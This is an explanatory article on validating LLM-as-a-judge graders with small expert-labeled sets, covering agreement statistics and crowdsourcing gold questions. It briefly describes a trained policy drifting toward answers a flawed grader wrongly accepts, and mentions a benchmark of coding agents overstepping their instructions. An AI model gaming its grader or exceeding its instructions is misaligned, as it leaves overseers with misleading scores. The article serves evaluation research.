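# Anchoring automated graders to small sets of expert-labeled examples

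## What a trusted labeled set is and what it is used for

A trusted set is a small collection of AI models' answers that qualified people have marked, and that developers use to check an automated grader. The *grader* is usually a language model that reads another model's answer to, say, a medical question and passes it, rejects it or gives it a score. Research papers also call it a judge, a verifier or an autograder. Graders make mistakes, and a straightforward way to find out how many is to have experts mark some of the same answers and compare the verdicts. *Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) calls such a collection a golden set, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) calls it a calibration dataset. The expert's verdict on an answer is called the *expert label*. Experts can be wrong too, so "trusted" means that their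 labels are used as the reference, not that every label is correct.

### Why models grade models

Many tests don't need a grader of this kind, because a simple program can score a multiple-choice exam and unit tests can check code. Free text is harder to score. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, who called grading with a language model "LLM-as-a-judge", used open-ended questions that mostly had no reference answer. They considered it extremely difficult to write a rule-based program to score the responses. Human experts can grade free text, but Dev, Paskov and colleagues, in *Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (2026), describe experts' time as expensive enough to be a bottleneck in evaluation. *Best Practice* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a body of nine countries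 and the European Union, gives consistency as another reason to automate, since the same grader can mark every model under test.

Collot and colleagues describe a routine in which developers run each model on a fixed set of prompts, have a grader mark every response, and compute the share that completes the task or breaks a safety rule. Developers use these shares when deciding which model to release.

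Grades can also serve as rewards for training a model, which requires far more of them than testing does. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues, 2026) describes training runs on medical questions in which each step required grading eight answers to each of 120 prompts. A full run of about 100 steps produced about 96,000 answers. A physician who spent five minutes on each answer would need 8,000 hours to grade them all.

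Checking whether the verdicts are right requires a reference from outside this arrangement. A grader that mistakes fluent prose for correct prose will probably do so again on a second reading, so consistency is weak evidence of accuracy. A second model may have the same fault, a possibility Plesner and colleagues raise about their own panel of three strong graders. Zheng and colleagues described several such faults in the models of 2023, including a bias toward longer answers and toward whichever of two answers came first. They also show a case in which GPT-4 could solve an elementary mathematics problem when asked separately, but misjudged other models' answers to it because those answers misled it.

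### A worked example

Suppose experts have marked 100 answers as right and 100 as wrong. A grader then marks the same 200 answers without seeing the experts' labels. It passes 90 of the right answers and 30 of the wrong ones.

| | Experts: right | Experts: wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grader passes | 90 | 30 | 120 |
| Grader rejects | 10 | 70 | 80 |
| Total | 100 | 100 | 200 |

This grader's *sensitivity*, the share of right answers that it passes, is 90/100, or 0.9. Its *specificity*, the share of wrong answers that it rejects, is 70/100, or 0.7. Someone who saw only the grader's verdicts would count 120 passes in 200 and report a pass rate of 60%, while the true rate is 50%. The errors don't cancel, because the grader passed 30 wrong answers and rejected only 10 right ones.

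The size of the distortion depends on the model under test. If a model is right on a share *x* of its answers, the grader will on average pass

0.9*x* + 0.3(1 − *x*) = 0.3 + 0.6*x*

of them. A model that is right 20% of the time therefore scores 42%, and one that is right 90% of the time scores 84%. The errors balance only at *x* = 0.75. Lee and colleagues use these same error rates to illustrate the point: below 75% the grader flatters a model, and above 75% it marks the model down.

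The slope of that line, 0.6, is called *Youden's J*, a statistic from diagnostic testing equal to sensitivity plus specificity minus one. Collot and colleagues recommend it for judging graders because it measures how much of a real difference between two models remains after grading. With *J* = 0.6, two models whose true rates are 10 points apart will appear 6 points apart. At *J* = 1 the grader is perfect. At *J* = 0 it passes right and wrong answers equally often, so its pass rate carries no information about the model. Below zero it does worse than chance, and reversing its verdicts would improve them. *J* does not depend on how many of the labeled answers are right, unlike several other agreement measures and the plain share of matching verdicts, which is 80% here.

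### Training against a grader

In reinforcement learning, the model being trained, called the *policy*, answers the same question several times. The grader scores each answer, and an update to the policy's weights makes the better-scored answers more likely and the worse-scored ones less likely. The cycle then repeats with new questions. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced the variant most relevant here, group relative policy optimization. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that this method compares each answer's score only with those of the other answers to the same question, by subtracting the group's average and dividing by its standard deviation. In a group of eight answers, two right and six wrong, the grader from the table passes on average 1.8 of the right answers and 1.8 of the wrong ones, so half of the answers the update reinforces are wrong.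 A right answer is still three times as likely to pass as a wrong one, so if the errors were random, the updates would on average favor right answers. Errors with a pattern are more dangerous. If the wrong answers that pass are mostly long, the updates reward length, and the policy can learn to write longer answers.

A single verdict of right or wrong is often too coarse for a long answer. A *rubric* replaces it with a list of requirements, and each *rubric criterion* is one yes-or-no question about the answer, such as whether it tells the patient to seek emergency care. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) attaches 7 to 20 criteria to each prompt, weighted 1.0 if essential, 0.7 if important and 0.3 if optional. In one version of the method, the grader checks each criterion separately, and the reward is the weight of the criteria met divided by the total weight. With one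 criterion of each kind, an answer that misses only the important one gets a reward of 1.3/2.0, or 0.65. Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, trace these methods back to 2022, when Constitutional AI used written principles to guide a model's feedback on answers. Gunjal and colleagues mostly had a language model draft the rubric from a reference answer, whereas for the research tasks in *Thomson* (2026), a technical report on models for law and other specialized fields, human experts wrote both the query and the list of what a competent response contains. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, however, reserves the word "rubric" for a scale of levels with explicit requirements for each.

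When a grader uses a rubric, experts label each criterion separately. The columns of the two-by-two table become "criterion met" and "criterion not met", and one answer yields many verdicts. Plesner and colleagues measure agreement on pairs of a response and a criterion. They point out that the result can differ from what drives learning, since the reward weights the criteria and then compares whole answers with one another. Labels on single criteria also test only whether the grader applies the rubric as an expert would, not whether the rubric contains the right criteria. To check that, an expert has to judge the answer as a whole.

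### Four jobs for the same labels

Developers use a trusted set in four ways, and the same 200 labels may be good enough for one and useless for another.

One use is to choose or adjust a grader. A team runs several candidate models or several wordings of the grading prompt over the labeled answers and keeps the best. Suppose a rival to the grader above passes 75 of the right answers and 10 of the wrong ones. It has lower sensitivity and higher specificity, and its *J* of 0.65 puts it slightly ahead. On 200 answers, a lead of 0.05 could easily be luck, and the more candidates a team tries, the more likely it is that the winner just happens to fit these particular answers. A team that chooses this way is assuming that an advantage on the labeled answers will persist on new ones. It also can't reuse those labels to measure the chosen grader fairly, because a score on the answers that guided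 the choice tends to be too high. Collot and colleagues therefore ask for additional labels, separate from the golden set, when a team tunes the threshold at which a grader passes an answer.

A less ambitious use of the labeled set is to report how well the grader agrees with experts. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science tells evaluators to validate automatic scores against human judgments on a representative sample, and Dev and colleagues urge benchmark developers to do this with domain experts before deploying a grader. Readers have to assume that the experts' labels are sound, although Dev and colleagues warn that human graders make errors. The agreement figures also have sampling error. With 100 right and 100 wrong answers, the usual 95% interval runs from about 0.84 to 0.96 for a sensitivity of 0.9, and from about 0.61 to 0.79 for a specificity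 of 0.7.

The labels can also correct an average. Once the grader's error rates are known, simple algebra can convert a reported 60% into an estimate of the true rate. *Prediction-powered inference* does this by correcting the average of many grader scores by the mean error on the labeled sample. Choosing between two graders requires only that their ranking hold on new answers, but a correction requires that the errors themselves stay the same. Suppose the grader has a sensitivity of 0.9 throughout, but its specificity falls from 0.7 on the trusted set to 0.5 on the answers of a newer model, whose mistakes are harder to spot. If that model also scores 60%, the old error rates imply that half its answers are right. In fact only a quarter are, since 0.9 × 0.25 + 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.6. Adding more labels of the old kind would narrow the margin of error without correcting the estimate.

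Every use of a trusted set depends most on the assumption that the labeled answers resemble the answers the grader will mark. The two groups must match in whatever features cause the grader's errors, which may be the subject, the length, the difficulty or the style of the model that wrote the answers, but they can differ in other ways. For this reason, Collot and colleagues want a golden set to include responses from several models. Lee and colleagues state the assumption explicitly in their main analysis, where test answers and calibration answers come from the same distribution, and then examine what happens when the distributions differ.

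The remaining use of a trusted set is to detect when the grader's errors change. If a provider has altered the model behind the grader, rerunning the grader on the old 200 answers may well expose the difference without new expert labels. If the policy has changed, the old answers cannot reveal the effect on the grader's errors, because the policy no longer gives answers like them. Plesner and colleagues acknowledge this limit in their own measurements, which use fixed responses and so do not describe the grader's errors as training changes the policy. To detect such a change, experts need to label enough fresh answers at intervals. If specificity fell from 0.7 to 0.6, a fresh sample with 100 wrong answers would show about 40 false passes instead of 30, a difference that chance alone produces fairly often.

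### What kinds of evidence bear on the assumptions

Whether the assumptions hold in practice is partly an empirical question. The oldest evidence comes from crowdsourcing, where companies have long mixed questions with known answers into the work of paid labelers. That experience can show how such checks become less effective over time, though people's mistakes may differ from a model's. Agreement studies compare automated graders with experts on the same answers. They can show how often the two differ on those answers and, when several experts mark each one, how often the experts differ among themselves. Disagreement among experts limits how much any comparison with them can prove.

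Under stated assumptions, a statistical proof can show how much a small labeled sample improves an estimate and how many expert labels a grader can replace, but it cannot show whether a particular grader meets those assumptions. Researchers check this directly with transfer tests, in which they measure a grader's errors on one set of answers and again on answers from other models or later dates. A failed test is a clear warning, though passing shows only that the grader handled the change the researchers tried.

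Only training experiments can show what a grader's errors do to a policy that learns from them. Plesner and colleagues compare this to asking whether a student whose teaching assistant marks 10% of the homework wrongly learns more than one whose assistant marks 30% wrongly. Researchers train policies against different graders, then score the finished policies another way. Experts can seldom mark that many answers, so a *reference panel* of stronger models often does the final scoring. Such an experiment can compare graders by the panel's standard, but it could miss a fault that the panel shares with the training grader.

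## Gold questions in crowdsourcing

Paid labeling platforms had to check large numbers of cheap judgments against a few reliable ones long before language models were used as graders. Customers of platforms such as Amazon Mechanical Turk and CrowdFlower post thousands of small tasks, like tagging a picture, and anonymous workers complete them for small payments. *Quality Control in Crowdsourcing* (Daniel, Kucherbaev and colleagues, 2018) attributes the need for checks to the workers' unknown and varied skills and motivations. The most common check is the *gold question*, a task whose answer the customer already knows, hidden among ordinary ones. If workers can't tell them apart, their accuracy on the gold questions should be a fair estimate of their accuracy on the rest.

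### The procedure

The customer first builds a gold pool by having experts answer a small number of tasks. Checco, Bates and Demartini (2018), in *All That Glitters is Gold*, list what a good pool needs, following earlier work by Oleson and colleagues (2011). The answers should be unambiguous and evenly spread over the options, the questions should look like ordinary tasks, and no worker should see the same question repeatedly. The pool should also be small, because experts are expensive and the customer pays workers for gold answers that add nothing to the data. Keeping the pool small conflicts with most of the other requirements.

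By default, CrowdFlower gave each worker a quiz of ten gold questions, then pages of ten tasks, each page including one gold question. To count as trusted, a worker had to answer at least four gold questions and get 70% of them right. The platform rejected workers who fell below that. A customer can instead keep every worker and, when several label the same item, give more weight to the answers of the more accurate ones.

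A check this short lets some poor workers through. On ten yes-or-no questions, someone guessing at random gets seven or more right 17% of the time, and a worker who is right 60% of the time does so 38% of the time. Later pages catch some of these people, but slowly, because each page has only one gold question.

A badly mixed gold pool is a worse problem than a small one, because adding questions doesn't fix it. *Crowdsourcing using Mechanical Turk* (Ipeirotis, 2011) describes a worker who rated web pages for adult content and marked almost all of them G, for general audiences. The worker was right on 99.9% of the G pages and less than 1% of the X-rated ones, so Youden's *J* for telling the two apart was roughly zero. Yet this worker would score about 90% on a gold pool with nine G pages for every X page, and about 50% on an evenly split pool. *Ensuring quality in crowdsourced search relevance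 evaluation* (Le, Edmonds and colleagues) studied this effect with workers who judged search results and found that an even spread of gold answers worked best.

### How many gold questions are enough

Each gold question takes up time that the worker could have spent on an item the customer needs labeled. Liu, Steyvers and Ihler, in *Scoring Workers in Crowdsourcing*, worked out the best division for numerical estimates such as prices. In their simplest model, worker *j*'s estimate of item *i* is

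*x*ᵢⱼ = *μ*ᵢ + *b*ⱼ + noise,

where *μ*ᵢ is the true value and *b*ⱼ is the worker's constant bias. The customer estimates the bias from the worker's average error on *k* gold questions, subtracts it from the worker's other estimates, and then averages the corrected estimates of the *r* workers who saw each item. The expected squared error is

(*σ*²/*r*)(1 + 1/*k*),

where *σ*² is the variance of the noise and the 1/*k* comes from not knowing the biases exactly. If each worker gives *ℓ* answers in all, *r* is proportional to *ℓ* − *k*, so the best *k* minimizes (1 + 1/*k*)/(*ℓ* − *k*). Setting the derivative to zero gives *k*² + 2*k* = *ℓ*, or *k* = √(*ℓ* + 1) − 1. Hence the rule of thumb that the number of gold questions should be about the square root of the number of answers a worker gives.

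For 100 answers, the optimum is nine gold questions. Using five or twenty would raise the error by less than 8%, but using one or fifty would raise it by about two-thirds. If workers differ in noise as well as bias, the rule becomes roughly √(3*ℓ*). Liu, Steyvers and Ihler tested the basic rule on 155 students' guesses at the prices of 80 household items and on 386 people's forecasts for 245 football games. It closely matched the best number of gold questions for football and was somewhat low for prices.

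The square-root rule is easy to misuse. It divides a fixed amount of labor to make the combined estimates accurate, not to assess individual workers, and the quiz above shows that ten questions establish little about any one person. The rule was also derived for numerical estimates, not right-or-wrong judgments. It doesn't transfer to model graders because running one on an entire trusted set costs little, and the scarce resource is the experts' time.

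### Estimating error rates without gold

If several workers label the same items, a customer can try to score the workers without gold questions. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) developed the standard method for estimating errors in patient records when nobody knew the true answers. The method starts with a provisional answer for each item, usually the majority vote. It estimates each worker's error rates against those answers, recomputes the answers with more weight on the workers who now look reliable, and repeats these two steps until nothing changes.

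This works well when workers make different mistakes. Suppose instead that three workers, A, B and C, check six answers, and A and B both mistake fluent prose for correct prose.

| Answer | Truth | A | B | C | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Right | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| 2 | Right | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| 3 | Wrong | Reject | Reject | Reject | Reject |
| 4 | Wrong | Reject | Reject | Reject | Reject |
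| 5 | Wrong but fluent | Pass | Pass | Reject | Pass |
| 6 | Wrong but fluent | Pass | Pass | Reject | Pass |

A and B look perfect when compared with the majority vote, while C seems to have rejected two of four right answers. The next round therefore gives A and B more weight, reaches the same six verdicts and stops. In fact C made no mistakes, and A and B passed half of the wrong answers. The method fails because it assumes that, for a given true answer, workers' errors are independent. Under that assumption, A and B making the same two mistakes would be an unlikely coincidence, so carelessness by C is the better explanation. Hiring more workers like A and B would strengthen the wrong conclusion, whereas an expert label on answer 5 would contradict both of them.

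In the price data that Liu, Steyvers and Ihler used, every worker tended to guess too low, an error that comparing workers with one another could not have revealed. They also analyzed a method that combines the two approaches by estimating biases and true values together from gold and ordinary items. In theory, it needs only about *ℓ*/√*n* gold questions per worker, where *ℓ* is the number of answers per worker and *n* is the number of ordinary items. For 100 answers per worker and 10,000 items, that is about one gold question. But when they simulated workers with biases and fitted a model that left biases out, the best number of gold questions rose to almost half of all answers, and the combined method did worse than scoring workers on gold alone.

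### How workers can recognize gold

Gold questions come up more often than ordinary tasks because the gold pool is much smaller than the job. Checco and colleagues consider a job with 100 gold questions and 2,000 ordinary tasks, each ordinary task shown to three workers. If every worker starts with a ten-question gold quiz, then after 50 workers each gold question has appeared five times on average, compared with a maximum of three for an ordinary task. The platform shows each gold question to a worker only once, so no single worker sees the repetition, but workers who pool the questions they see can find it by counting.

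Checco and colleagues built a browser plug-in that helps workers detect gold questions. It computes a fingerprint of every task on the page and sends it to a shared server, which groups near-identical fingerprints and flags the tasks that recur unusually often. They then replayed the logs of real labeling jobs as though every worker had used the plug-in, answered the flagged questions as before and ignored the rest. In a job with 76,183 judgments, the time spent fell by about half once the server had enough data. In some versions of another job it fell to a fifth, with workers answering two questions out of ten. Average measured accuracy stayed above the 70% threshold throughout, so a customer relying on gold questions would not have noticed that most of the labels on a page were worthless.

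This was a simulation that assumed everyone colluded. A follow-up, *Adversarial Attacks on Crowdsourcing Quality Control* (Checco, Bates and Demartini, 2020), estimated that colluders would save almost no time if only a tenth of the workers took part. It also reported a live experiment in which 244 workers sorted customer reviews of shoes and clothes by whether they mentioned a problem with size or fit. When a plug-in flagged all the gold questions in advance, average accuracy rose from 79.4% to 87.3%, and workers did not neglect the unflagged questions. When it flagged gold unreliably, accuracy was no different from that of a group without the plug-in. However, the workers knew that the customer had supplied the plug-in, and people who install such a tool themselves to save time may well behave differently.

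### Replies to recognition

Enlarging the pool of gold questions makes them harder to spot, but by the 2018 estimate, raising their share from 4.4% to 12.4% of all questions would add 54% to the cost of the job. Serving the least-seen gold question first, which seems cheaper, made no significant difference to the attack when Checco and colleagues simulated it in 2020.

Fresh gold is more promising. Oleson and colleagues proposed *programmatic gold*, in which software generates many gold questions from a seed of questions written by people. This produces more gold questions per expert answer and reduces repetition. The variants have to differ enough, though, because the plug-in groups near-identical questions together, and Checco and colleagues regard constantly new gold as ideal but costly to design. A 2012 patent application, Google's *Method and System for Identifying and Maintaining Gold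 Units*, describes software that retires gold questions that are old or prove too subjective, and picks replacements using workers' responses and accuracy. That saves expert time, but an error shared by the accurate workers could enter the gold pool and then count against anyone who avoided it.

Another response is to give up some of the secrecy. With *visible gold*, workers learn after answering that a question was a test and see what they got wrong. Hettiachchi, Schaekermann and colleagues (2021), in *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help*, had workers draw boxes around every face in 140 photographs and scored how well the boxes overlapped with the correct ones, from 0 to 100. Without gold, the average score was 73.7. Including one visible gold question for every four ordinary ones raised it to 75.5, and an improved design raised it to 79.3. That design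 tested workers often at the start and less often later, showed them their running accuracy, paid bonuses and blocked people who kept failing. Adjusting pay to the number of faces, or splitting up the work, did not beat the baseline.

The study had no group with hidden gold, so it can't show that visible gold is better. Some of the gain may also have come from which workers stayed, since many left after a few tasks once they met the tests. Hettiachchi and colleagues acknowledge that visible gold is easier for workers to point out to one another. Checco and colleagues' live experiment is closer to a direct comparison, but there too the platform told workers about missed gold questions after each page, so it compared knowing that a question was gold before answering with finding out afterwards.

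### Golden questions for preference data

Labeling for language models brought the problem back in a harder form. Annotators often choose the better of two responses, and reasonable people disagree about many such pairs, so a wrong answer on a gold question may reflect taste rather than carelessness. Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, conclude that golden questions should have near-certain answers and the same format as ordinary ones. They find candidates with a reward model, which is trained to predict which response people prefer, and keep the pairs it predicts most confidently. On most of six datasets, its predictions matched the recorded labels for more than 90% of the pairs in the most confident tenth.

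In one experiment, 90 annotators each judged nine pairs of responses. Two of the pairs were gold questions, and annotators earned a bonus for getting both right. Half of the annotators saw gold questions that looked like the other pairs, while the other half saw the same two questions with an instruction to pick a particular response.

| Type of golden question | Accuracy on ordinary pairs, passed both | Accuracy on ordinary pairs, failed at least one |
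|---|---|---|
| Looks ordinary | 92.2% | 81.1% |
| Contains an instruction | 90.3% | 83.3% |

The disguised questions separated careful from careless annotators by 11 points instead of 7. With 45 people per version and seven ordinary pairs each, this is weak evidence of a difference, though in the expected direction. The seven ordinary pairs also had fairly clear answers, so the experiment shows little about how those who passed would do on difficult ones. Choosing gold questions by certainty has the same weakness. The questions are fair and catch inattention, but an annotator can pass them all and still lack the judgment for close cases. Hettiachchi and colleagues want gold to include edge cases and ambiguous tasks, which is hard to reconcile with choosing questions that have near-certain answers.

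Liu, Cai and colleagues also analyze annotators who adjust their effort to the test. If effort were fixed, the chance of wrongly failing a good annotator would shrink exponentially with the number of golden questions. But a strategic annotator responds to a more precise test by working less, because a wide margin above the pass mark no longer makes passing any safer. Effort falls toward the level needed to pass, and the remaining randomness in who gets the bonus shrinks only in proportion to 1/√(*n* log *n*) for *n* golden questions, so going from 10 to 100 questions reduces it by a factor of about 4.5.

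### From workers to model graders

The same lessons about the composition of a trusted set apply to automated graders. A grader that passes nearly everything will look accurate on a set of mostly right answers, just as Ipeirotis's worker would on mostly G pages. Agreement among several graders can hide a shared error, as it does with A and B. Selecting trusted answers by a model's confidence would be a worse mistake here than with human annotators, because it would remove the cases that are hard for models.

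Automated graders mostly don't need the secrecy that crowdsourcing platforms use for gold questions. A grader isn't paid and doesn't share answers with other graders, so a developer has little reason to hide trusted items among ordinary answers unless those items have leaked into the grader's training data. The developer also can't reduce errors as a platform does, by hiring hundreds of people, dropping the worst and letting the rest outvote one another's mistakes. When one grader marks every answer in a training run, it makes the same kind of mistake thousands of times.

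In training, the policy corresponds to the strategic annotator. It can drift toward answers that the grader wrongly accepts, even with no intent to cheat and no access to the trusted set. Gold questions at least test the annotators themselves on their current work. The nearest equivalent in training is to have experts label fresh answers from the current policy.

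## Measures of agreement between graders and experts

When experts and a grader have marked the same answers, a team has to choose which measure of agreement to report. Common measures can rank the same two graders in opposite orders. Most also change with the share of right answers in the expert-labeled set, even if the grader's error rates stay the same.

### The common measures

*Raw agreement*, the share of matching verdicts, is (90 + 70)/200, or 0.80, in the 200-answer example.

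*Cohen's kappa* allows for the matches that chance alone would produce:

*κ* = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ)/(1 − *p*ₑ),

where *p*ₒ is raw agreement and *p*ₑ is the agreement to expect if the grader and the experts gave their verdicts independently, each at their usual pass rate. The grader passed 60% of the answers and the experts 50%. By chance they would both pass 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30 of the answers and both reject 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.20, so *p*ₑ is 0.50 and kappa is 0.30/0.50, or 0.60.

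*Macro-F1* is the unweighted average of the F1 scores for two classes, passes and rejections. The F1 score of a class is 2m/(2m + d), where m is the number of matches in that class and d is the total number of disagreements. This gives 180/(180 + 40), or 0.82, for passes and 140/(140 + 40), or 0.78, for rejections, so macro-F1 is about 0.80.

For scores on a scale, researchers often report a *rank correlation*. Spearman's version replaces each score with its rank and correlates the two lists of ranks, giving 1 for the same order and 0 for no relation. It ignores the level of the scores, so a grader that scored every answer 23 points above the expert would still have a perfect rank correlation.

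*LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) advises interpreting correlation and agreement separately. In *Judge's Verdict* (2025), 36 of 54 graders reached a correlation of at least 0.80 with human scores, but only 27 of those also had a kappa within or above the range of the human annotators.

Correlation also depends on whether it is measured on individual responses or on averages. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) reports correlations of 0.14 to 0.60 between graders and people on 300 individual responses, depending on the trait. Agreement was substantially better for each model's average score, because averaging removes much of the noise. A grader can therefore rank models well while scoring individual responses poorly.

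### Why the pass rate matters

In the table below, the grader's sensitivity stays at 0.9 and its specificity at 0.7. Only the share of the 200 answers that are right varies.

| Measure | 10% right | 50% right | 90% right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement | 0.72 | 0.80 | 0.88 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.28 | 0.60 | 0.47 |
| Macro-F1 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.73 |
| Youden's *J* | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

Raw agreement rises with the share of right answers because this grader grades right answers more accurately than wrong ones. Kappa is lower when 90% of answers are right than when 50% are, because the grader and the experts both pass most answers, which raises chance agreement from 0.50 to 0.77. Macro-F1 falls because the 90% set has only 20 wrong answers. The grader rejects 14 of them but also 18 right ones, so the F1 score for rejections drops to 0.54.

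Scores from sets with different pass rates therefore can't show which grader is better. A reader who saw a kappa of 0.60 on one benchmark and 0.47 on another could wrongly conclude that they came from two graders of different quality. Raw agreement is also misleading at a 90% pass rate, because a grader that passed everything would score 0.90, higher than the grader in the table.

That useless grader scores zero on kappa, which is a good reason to prefer kappa to raw agreement. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026), a study of answers to users showing signs of psychosis, used kappa rather than F1 because most verdicts were expected to be negative. Its kappas ranged from 0.34 to 1.00 across graders and criteria. Some of that spread may come from how often answers met each criterion, since kappa also depends on the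 pass rate.

The problem is worst for rare faults. In *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), which tests whether coding agents overstep their instructions, one grader had a kappa of 0.85 with human annotators on one type of violation and about −0.01 and −0.02 on two others. The paper attributes the low values to the rarity of those violations. Rarity alone can shrink kappa toward zero but can't make it negative, because kappa always has the same sign as *J*. If 200 answers include two violations, and a grader misses both and flags two harmless answers instead, raw agreement is 98% but kappa is −0.01. Two violations are too few to judge the grader by, but the low kappa is a good reason to doubt it.

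*Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) omits kappa for its skewed sets and reports raw agreement with two alternatives, PABAK and Gwet's AC1. For two classes, PABAK is twice the raw agreement minus one, so, like raw agreement, it would give the higher score in the 90% column to the grader that passes everything. AC1 would also score that grader higher, at 0.89 against 0.84.

Ties can also distort a comparison between measures. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 graders on MT-Bench, where people chose the better of two answers or called a tie. The grader with the highest kappa had a raw agreement of 0.85 and a kappa of 0.51. They attribute such gaps to chance agreement, but if the three labels were equally common, a raw agreement of 0.85 would give a kappa of about 0.77. Much of the remaining gap is probably because their raw agreement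 excludes the pairs that people called ties.

### The case for Youden's J

*J* stays at 0.60 in every column of the table because it measures accuracy on right and wrong answers separately. Collot and colleagues recommend reporting it as *balanced accuracy*, the average of sensitivity and specificity. Balanced accuracy equals (*J* + 1)/2, which is 0.80 for the example grader, so it always ranks graders in the same order as *J*.

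In one example, 8.3% of 1,000 responses broke a safety rule. Grader A caught 76% of the violations and cleared 85% of the acceptable responses, while grader B caught 57% and cleared 92%. B scores higher on raw agreement (0.90 to 0.85) and macro-F1 (0.71 to 0.68) because acceptable responses outnumber violations by eleven to one. A scores higher on *J* (0.61 to 0.49) and would preserve more of a real difference in violation rates between two models.

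Collot and colleagues also simulated 100,000 choices among three graders. In 75% of them, the grader with the highest balanced accuracy was the one that ranked five models best, compared with 71% for macro-F1 and 68% for raw agreement. The simulation assumed that each grader's error rates were the same for every model, the condition under which *J* works best. Although it does not depend on the pass rate, *J* can vary with the model being graded. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a grader whose *J* on biology questions was 0.38 for one model's answers and 0.09 for another's.

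*J* also gives both kinds of error equal weight, which may not suit the job. Grader A flagged 196 responses to find 63 violations, and grader B flagged 116 to find 47. A team that reviews every flag by hand might reasonably choose B. Publishing the full two-by-two table lets readers calculate whichever measure they need.

### How precise a small set can be

For an observed agreement *p* on *n* independent labels, the usual 95% interval is approximately

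*p* ± 1.96√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*).

| Labels | 95% interval for 80% agreement |
|---|---|
| 50 | 69% to 91% |
| 200 | 74% to 86% |
| 1,000 | 77.5% to 82.5% |

Halving the width of the confidence interval around a grader's agreement rate takes four times as many labels. With 50 labels, a team can't tell a grader that agrees with experts 70% of the time from one that agrees 90% of the time.

The precision of *J* depends mostly on the rarer class. With 100 right and 100 wrong answers, the interval around a *J* of 0.60 runs from about 0.49 to 0.71. With 180 right and 20 wrong, it runs from about 0.39 to 0.81. A skewed set wastes much of the experts' work, though it doesn't bias *J*.

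Counting each rubric criterion as a separate label can make a set look larger than it is. *ClinConsensus* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) checked a medical grader on 82,500 verdicts, which came from 11 models' answers to 250 cases with 30 criteria each. A badly worded criterion can cause the same error in all 11 answers, so the verdicts are not independent. If errors on the same answer have even a modest correlation of 0.2, then 1,000 verdicts from 100 answers with ten criteria each provide about as much information as 360 independent ones.

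### Comparison with the experts' own agreement

A kappa of 0.6 may be poor on a task where experts nearly always agree and excellent on one where they often differ. Many studies therefore calculate the same measure between experts and use it as a *human benchmark*. If the grader-expert and expert-expert comparisons use the same answers, the pass rate affects them in much the same way. They should also use the same kind of reference. If the grader is compared with the consensus of three experts but each expert is compared with only one other, the grader has an easier target, because a consensus is less erratic than a single person.

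Matching the benchmark doesn't show that a grader is right. Suppose ten of 100 answers recommend an outdated dose, and two physicians pass them out of habit. A grader trained on old textbooks would also pass them and agree with both physicians, while a grader that correctly rejected all ten would lose ten percentage points of agreement with each. Two automated graders in *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) illustrate how shared tendencies raise agreement. Their scores correlated at 0.53 with each other but only at 0.28 and 0.34 with human ratings, and both graders scored too high on average.

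### The alternative annotator test

Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, turned the human benchmark into a statistical test of whether a grader can stand in for a human annotator. At least three people label the same items, usually 50 to 100, and the grader labels them too. The test then proceeds as follows:

1. Leave out one annotator. For each item, measure how well the grader's label matches those of the remaining annotators, and do the same for the annotator left out.
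2. Calculate the share of items on which the grader matches the others at least as well as the annotator does, and the share on which the annotator does at least as well as the grader. Ties count toward both.
3. Subtract a margin from the annotator's share, because a grader is cheaper. The suggested margin is 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for skilled annotators and 0.1 for crowd workers. The grader wins if its share is significantly above the result.
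4. Repeat this for every annotator, with a correction for running several tests. The grader passes if it wins against at least half of them.

Suppose that on 100 items the grader and a physician tie on 80, the grader is closer to the other physicians on 8, and the physician is closer on 12. The grader then ties or wins on a share of 0.88, and the physician on 0.92. With a margin of 0.2, the grader has to beat 0.72 and passes easily, even though the physician was closer more often. With a margin of 0.1, it has to beat 0.82, and the difference is no longer significant. When Calderon and colleagues varied the margin for four models, nearly every model passed on nearly every dataset at margins above 0.3, and almost none did at margins below 0.05.

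On nine of ten datasets, at least one of six models passed at the suggested margins with some form of prompting. But skewed labels can make the test too easy to pass. In one set of ratings for the consistency of summaries, the majority rating was 5 for 89% of the items, so a grader that always answered 5 would tie often enough to pass. Calderon and colleagues propose giving more weight to items with rare labels, much as balanced accuracy does. They also describe a version of the test for a single expert, which checks whether the grader or a non-expert comes closer to the expert's labels.

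The test rewards agreement with the annotators as a group. Calderon and colleagues prove that a grader that always gives the annotators' majority label does at least as well as every annotator on every item. That grader would get the maximum score even where the majority was wrong.

### When different people label different items

The alternative annotator test needs the same people to label many of the same items, which is often impractical with busy experts. *ALTRA-TEST* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes this requirement. It needs at least three human labels per item but doesn't use the labelers' identities. The test repeatedly resamples the items, draws three human labels for each, and replaces one of the three with the grader's label. It then compares agreement among the labels before and after the replacement, using Krippendorff's alpha, a measure similar to kappa that works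 with more than two raters.

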